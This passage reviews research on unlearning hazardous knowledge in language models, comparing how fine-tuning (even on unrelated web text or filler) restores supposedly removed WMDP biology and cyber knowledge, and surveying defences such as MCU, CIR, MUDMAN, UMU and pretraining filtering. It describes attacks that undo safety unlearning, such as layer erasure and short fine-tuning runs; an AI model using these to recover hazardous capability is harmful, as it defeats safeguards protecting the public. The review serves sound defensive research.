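All the results so far come from multiple-choice questions. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the written replies from 1 to 10. They fine-tuned on paragraphs of general knowledge that GPT-4 had written about the subjects of 15 questions, with an extra check to remove any answers.

One of their methods, gradient ascent with a KL term, is the same combination as Doshi and Stickland's reduced LLMU. It lowered Zephyr's average grade from 5.92 to 2.19, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.14. On Llama-3-8B, the grade fell from 3.69 to 2.61, then rose to 3.93. Fine-tuning on gibberish didn't have this effect, so disturbing the weights is evidently not enough by itself. In a multiple-choice test of plain gradient ascent, accuracy was 24.7% with no fine-tuning, 25.1% after fine-tuning on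 gibberish and 47.8% after fine-tuning on the related paragraphs.

Relevant replies get higher grades, so a fluent reply on the right subject can score well even if it contains little information. One reply that got a 6 was a general essay on smart home security. The return to 6.14 therefore shows that the model could write sensibly about these subjects again, but it is weaker evidence that the model gave the specific information.

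A separate experiment with a Harry Potter novel avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat memorise several paragraphs, used gradient ascent to unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters. They gave the model the first half of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.84 after memorisation, 0.19 after unlearning and 0.78 after fine-tuning. As a control, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never memorised the paragraphs, and its match was 0.14. A model can't deduce a novel's exact wording from facts about its characters, so the wording must have survived in the weights. Hu and colleagues ran this control for the novel and for two sets of invented data, but not for WMDP.

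### How unrelated can the text be?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly compared harmless and targeted fine-tuning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models with prompts, changes to the activations, and short fine-tuning runs. The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology. The best attack on the weights or activations raised RMU's score from 26% to 57% and ELM's from 24% to 71%, while the best prompt attacks reached only 34% and 38%. TAR scored only 36% under attack, but it had lost most of its general ability, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2 out of 10.

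Their headline finding is that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. (They write that every run stayed within 16 steps, but their own list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.)

Those results come from text about biology. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikitext's general articles for 50 steps had effects similar to those of the simpler prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning on biology papers was more powerful. Doshi and Stickland trained on their web pages for 20 times as long and typically needed about 100 steps. Unrelated text seems to work, but more slowly than related text, so the figure of 16 steps shouldn't be applied to it.

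### Doubts about the tests

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Zhili Feng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can raise a score without uncovering anything. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it can't have known TOFU's 200 invented authors. They turned the benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, trained the model on 100 to 500 of them, and found that its accuracy on the others rose significantly. They attribute this to patterns in the questions that help a model pick the right option. (There are ten questions per author, so the training questions might also have given away something about authors in the test, although the paper describes the people as distinct.)

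This objection applies mainly to Deeb and Roger, who trained and tested on questions of the same kind. Their control with invented birthdays resolves it only for the birthdays. But a model without the knowledge could reach 88% of the original model's score only if the patterns in the questions were remarkably strong. Łucki and colleagues used just ten examples, which gave their model little chance to learn such patterns. Doshi and Stickland trained their models on ordinary web pages, which could hardly have taught them the habits of WMDP's question writers.

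(Feng and colleagues also misreport one result. They write that five retain-set examples brought RMU to 62.4%. In the paper by Łucki and colleagues, those five examples came from the forget set, and the retain-set result is the 61.6% from ten examples.)

Feng and colleagues' objection to lettered answers affects more of the evidence. Their fine-tuned models came close to their original WMDP biology scores when the most probable letter was taken as the answer, but recovered much less, particularly with NPO, when the probabilities of the answer texts were compared instead. Doshi and Stickland, Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues all relied on multiple-choice accuracy, so any of them may have overstated what a model could put into words.

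The written replies collected by Hu and colleagues largely counter this objection for gradient ascent but support it for RMU. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version of Zephyr from 30.9% to 48.1% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 51.8% for the original model. But the average grade for its written replies rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, far below the original's 5.92, and most of those replies still repeated a single token.

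Hu and colleagues then erased the layer that RMU had corrupted and fine-tuned again. The grade for written replies rose to 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy was only 40.3%. Erasing a layer adds no knowledge of biology, so this suggests that much of the knowledge had survived elsewhere in the network and that the corrupted layer was keeping it out of the replies. It also means that the 72.0% for Llama with RMU may overstate what an attacker would get by asking for written explanations. Longer fine-tuning might restore those too, but Doshi and Stickland measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions.

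### Who could do this

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do the same to a model that stays on the company's servers. General web text makes the attack easier in both cases because the attacker doesn't need any hazardous material. A service that screens uploaded files would find nothing wrong with them, and a customer with no bad intentions could undo the unlearning by accident. Doshi and Stickland knew of no deployed system that relied on either unlearning method.

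Replying online to similar attacks by other researchers, one of RMU's authors said the original paper focused mostly on fine-tuning services, where the provider can run unlearning last so the customer never trains the unlearned model. The author was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking", a name for methods that disrupt a model's processing of harmful requests, might describe it better.

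The reply is a good one for hosted models. If the provider always applies RMU last, the customer can only use prompts, which recovered little after RMU. The provider would have to repeat RMU for every customer's model and check each time that it hadn't damaged what the customer paid for. That could be a problem for a customer working in virology, where RMU halved Zephyr's MMLU score. This defence isn't available with open weights, because the user can always fine-tune after the developer has finished.

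## Why unrelated training restores knowledge, and whether newer methods prevent it

Doshi and Stickland explain their results by proposing that unlearning leaves knowledge intact behind a filter. If they are right, unlearning should change a model only slightly, and later training on any topic should restore the answers by undoing that change. The filter might be so fragile that any change to the weights breaks it, or ordinary training might push the weights back towards their values before unlearning. Hu and colleagues' experiment counts against the first explanation, because training on gibberish changed the weights but left accuracy at chance.

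### Reversal in a network small enough to read

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks whose weights a person can read directly. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", where each letter is an input that is either on or off. Each bracketed clause stands for one piece of knowledge. The researchers erased one or two clauses until the network never recognised them but still recognised the others. They then fine-tuned the network only on examples of the remaining clauses.

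They counted a clause as recovered if the network recognised 80% of its examples within 60 epochs (passes over the data). After gradient ascent, the clause recovered in 46% of runs, at a median of 37 epochs. When the clauses shared some inputs, it recovered in 83% of runs, at a median of 25 epochs. Gradient ascent had barely moved the weights. The cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after erasure was at most 0.002, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

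To see how recovery happened, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights: $d_0$, from the erased network back to the original, and $d_f$, from the erased network to the fine-tuned one. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and measured

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

After gradient ascent and training on unrelated clauses, this value was 0.98 or 0.99 for the erased clause. Random movement would average about 0.3 to 0.4, because each comparison covers only four to eight weights. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reverses the erasure.

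That may well be right, but the number is weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't measure how far the weights moved, and more than half of the gradient-ascent runs with separate clauses never recovered. It would also be the same whether the weights moved back or further away. Since the inputs within a clause are interchangeable, training would tend to raise or lower their weights together even if it reversed nothing.

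The network had also learned the "unrelated" clauses in its original training. Similarly, a language model's pretraining includes many web pages, so fine-tuning on OpenWebText might move the model back towards its earlier state in the same way. Kodama and colleagues leave the test on larger models to future work.

### Sentence structure

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning text. They took a Llama-2-7B model that could answer questions about TOFU's invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested it on those authors' full names. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, with fine-tuning on questions about the full names of different authors. To measure the similarity of two sentences, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer one,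 and subtracted the result from 1. The questions about different authors' names scored 0.45 against the questions about the unlearned names, and the other questions about the ten authors scored 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same ten authors brought back none of their names, even though many of the answers include them. Training on name questions about different authors brought the forgotten names back within a few updates. A model never trained on the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of training, so the names must have survived unlearning.

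Yoon and colleagues trace this to stock phrases. Many of the forgotten answers begin with some version of "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed that phrase more than the name that follows it. When fine-tuning restored the phrase, the model produced the name again. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. The model also retained more about the other authors, with a word overlap with the correct answers of 0.41, compared with 0.10 without the paraphrases.

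This is harder to apply to Doshi and Stickland's models. Their forget texts were Wikipedia articles, research papers and passages on hacking, which have no single stock phrase, and OpenWebText does not consist of questions. Yoon and colleagues did test unrelated text when they repeated experiments from BLUR, a benchmark whose creators had reported that closely related text restores more knowledge. When they trained on each text for the same number of steps and took the best result at any point in training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages on Harry Potter.

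They attribute this to sentence structure too, but the similarity scores they compare, 0.18 for the filler and 0.19 for the passages, are too low and too close to explain much. They also measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise when a damaged model becomes fluent again. That might be why filler worked here, while gibberish failed in the multiple-choice test by Hu and colleagues. The main experiments cover gradient ascent and two related methods, but not RMU.

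### Directions that many texts share

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget texts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. For each component $\mathbf{v}_k$ they measured how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack undid:

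$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle \mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_r,\ \mathbf{v}_k \rangle}{\langle \mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_o,\ \mathbf{v}_k \rangle}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_o$, $\mathbf{h}_u$ and $\mathbf{h}_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. Gradient ascent had mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often undid more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in minor components.

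Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from a simplified, linear model of training, in which the recovery ratio after $T$ steps is about $1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant. A component with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps to recover. The derivation assumes the new training data have the same dominant components as the forget texts. This is a safe assumption for their attack, which retrains the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other 20%. It may also hold for web pages, if the dominant components reflect general features of English, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure this.

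The three explanations are compatible. Many sentences share a stock phrase, and Kodama and colleagues' networks recovered more often when their clauses shared inputs. Unlearning seems to act largely on what the forgotten texts have in common with other texts, and ordinary training keeps repairing that. This probably describes gradient ascent better than the idea of a filter in one place. RMU is closer to a filter, since Hu and colleagues restored much of the knowledge to written replies by erasing the corrupted layer and fine-tuning again.

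### Unlearning in the minor components

If training repairs the dominant components first, an unlearning method could leave them alone. Xiao and colleagues built minor component unlearning (MCU) to do this. They run the original model on the forget texts and find the direction of the average activation and the $K-1$ directions of greatest variance around it. During unlearning, they remove those $K$ directions from every activation $\mathbf{h}$:

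$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{minor}} = \mathbf{h} - V V^{\top} \mathbf{h}$$

Here $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the $K$ directions. Xiao and colleagues then compute an existing unlearning loss on the remainder. They tried this with RMU and MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks until they are orthogonal to the original outputs. They also combined MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient before each weight update.

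| Task | Method | MMLU | Unlearned | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (original 64.0%) | RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| | MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (original 57.6%) | RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
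| | MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| | MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

(The question sets are deduplicated and filtered versions of WMDP, so the original scores differ from those in earlier tables. The original model scores 65.1% on MMLU.)

With the full combination, the model remained near chance on biology after retraining on four fifths of the forgotten facts, and it lost less than one point on MMLU. In Deeb and Roger's version of this test, the older methods had recovery rates of at least 88%.

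Most of the improvement comes from CIR, however. On biology, CIR alone lowers the score after relearning by 29 points, and adding MCU lowers it by another three. Without CIR, MCU lowers it by about one point. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which makes their method look better than it is. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR shrinks the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that reduction comes from a higher score before relearning.

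They report similar gains on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They did not test jailbreak prompts or fine-tuning on general web text, though retraining on the forgotten facts themselves is probably a harder test than fine-tuning on web text.

### Rehearsing the attack

Other methods simulate fine-tuning attacks during unlearning and train the model to withstand them. TAR, an early example, resisted attack in Che and colleagues' tests, but it also removed most of the model's general ability.

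Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to get the resistance without the damage. They train a copy of the model, the adversary, to do well on the forget set, then compute the unlearning gradient on this copy and apply it to the main model. They reason that ordinary unlearning leaves the harmful circuits inactive, so that gradients no longer affect them, and that training the adversary reactivates them. They also rescale each gradient to a constant size, so that unlearning does not slow down, and discard every component whose sign conflicts with that of the retain-set gradient. This last step, which they call disruption masking, accounts for most of their improvement over TAR.

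Sondej and colleagues put that improvement at 40% over a version of TAR whose first stage they had removed. In the WMDP experiment, they allowed MMLU to fall by at most one point. But their models have only 14 million to one billion parameters, and the model in the WMDP experiment scored just 43.5% after the same fine-tuning even without unlearning. The results can't be compared with those for MCU.

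Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out a weakness in earlier rehearsal methods. TAR checks that the model is still capable before the simulated attack, but not that it can still learn afterwards. A model that hardly responds to any training would pass that check and resist relearning, but it would be of little use to a customer who wants to fine-tune it.

Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning, with weights $\theta_0$. In each round, a copy of the model being defended relearns the forgotten answers for 20 steps, and they record the change in its weights, $\Delta$, after 5, 10 and 20 steps. They add the same $\Delta$ to the defended model, $\theta_\phi$, and to a frozen copy of $\theta_0$, and train the defended model to minimise

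$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_\phi + \Delta) + \lambda_R\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[\text{KL}(q_{\theta_0+\Delta} \,\Vert\, p_{\theta_\phi+\Delta})\big]$$

The first term keeps the forgotten answers suppressed even after the attack. The second compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the retain set, $q$ for the frozen copy and $p$ for the defended model. Because both models have received $\Delta$, this term penalises only the changes that the defence makes, not ordinary learning. After 100 updates, the researchers take the last five checkpoints, fine-tune each briefly on sorting news articles by subject, and use the results to choose which checkpoint to release.

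They tested UMU on TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learn in pretraining. Harmful retraining used 10% of the forget set and tested the rest. Benign fine-tuning used 1,000 general instructions from the Alpaca collection. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where GD (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set:

| Benchmark | Method | Unlearned | Harmful retraining | Benign fine-tuning | News task |
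|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | GD | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0 |
| | GD + UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2 |
| | RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 79.7 |
| | RMU + UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 15.4 | 84.0 |
| FaithUn | GD | 0.0 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 80.9 |
| | GD + UMU | 0.0 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 84.8 |
| | RMU | 0.0 | 52.6 | 14.3 | 78.1 |
| | RMU + UMU | 0.0 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 83.2 |

The middle columns show how much the model still knows of what it was meant to forget, measured by word overlap on TOFU and multiple-choice accuracy on FaithUn, so lower is better. The news column shows accuracy on the news task after training on it, where the original model reaches 86.7.

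UMU clearly helps, and it also leaves the models better at learning new tasks. Much of the second benefit comes from the matched reference. When Li, Tao and colleagues compared the GD model on TOFU with a frozen copy that had not received $\Delta$, relearning was about as low (23.9), but accuracy on the news task fell to 78.9. Even with UMU, the RMU model recovers more than half of the TOFU answers after harmful retraining.

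The benign test is weaker evidence about Doshi and Stickland's attack because, on TOFU, the benign training restored little even in undefended models, which left little for a defence to prevent. Training on the 1,000 instructions raised the undefended GD model's score by less than two points and RMU's by about six, whereas 1,000 steps on web pages had restored nearly everything in the original study. The FaithUn results are more informative because the undefended models recovered noticeably more there.

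(Two details in the paper need care. The abstract credits an average reduction of 30.4 points in harmful relearning to all four base methods, but the results give that figure for three of them. With NPO, which hardly relearned in the first place, the average is about 23.5. And a FaithUn score of exactly zero is hard to square with the stated rule of stopping at 33% accuracy, unless the researchers scored only questions that the unlearned model got wrong.)

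### The methods that forget most give back most

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared a dozen methods on four models and ran the same relearning attack on eleven of the methods. The attack makes five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. On Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% on WMDP biology, the attack raised the score from 32.9% to 69.4% for RMU, from 52.9% to 69.4% for NPO, and from 64.1% to 69.8% for an unlearning version of DPO. A variant called Adaptive-RMU had looked the most effective before the attack, at 26.9%, but its score rose to 68.7%.

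Scores therefore recovered most for the methods that had looked best before the attack. This is partly arithmetic, because if every model returns to about the same score, the one that fell furthest regains the most. Even so, a low score straight after unlearning did not show how much knowledge the method had removed.

Three methods, including gradient ascent with a KL term, stayed near chance after the attack. They had also fallen to roughly chance on the rest of MMLU, so there was little left to recover. Gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B was an exception. It had damaged general ability just as badly, but the attack still restored 16.5 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

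Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. Across the eleven attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with larger changes on the forget texts tended to recover more knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.65). Methods that had done almost nothing contribute to that correlation because there was no lost knowledge to recover, but a large internal change clearly doesn't prove that knowledge was removed.

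Their fourth model, Qwen3-32B, is the only one in these tests well above nine billion parameters, and most methods failed to remove the knowledge from it even before any attack. It scored 81.5% on biology originally and 83.0% after RMU. The paper lists only one set of settings for each method, so poor tuning may explain this rather than the model's size. Either way, these results give no evidence that the newer defences work at that size.

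### Leaving the texts out of pretraining

Later training can't uncover hazardous knowledge in a model that never read the hazardous texts. Kodama and colleagues tested a small version of this case by training a network from random weights to imitate the original on every clause except the target. With separate clauses, fine-tuning on the others never produced the missing clause, and fine-tuning on all the clauses together failed to teach it within 60 epochs. Training on the missing clause alone taught it in a median of 17 epochs, compared with 7 after gradient ascent.

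The evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, whereas 50 documents were enough to undo RMU in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. Combining CIR and MCU may come closer to the filtered models' resistance, but Xiao and colleagues attacked that combination with a much smaller set of facts, so the two results don't show which would withstand an attack longer.

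Filtering has drawbacks that unlearning avoids. A developer has to decide what data to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and can't apply that decision to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Filtering also removes knowledge that vetted professionals may need, although a developer who can afford two training runs could keep a separate model for them. A filtered model can still use a hazardous paper that a user pastes into the prompt.
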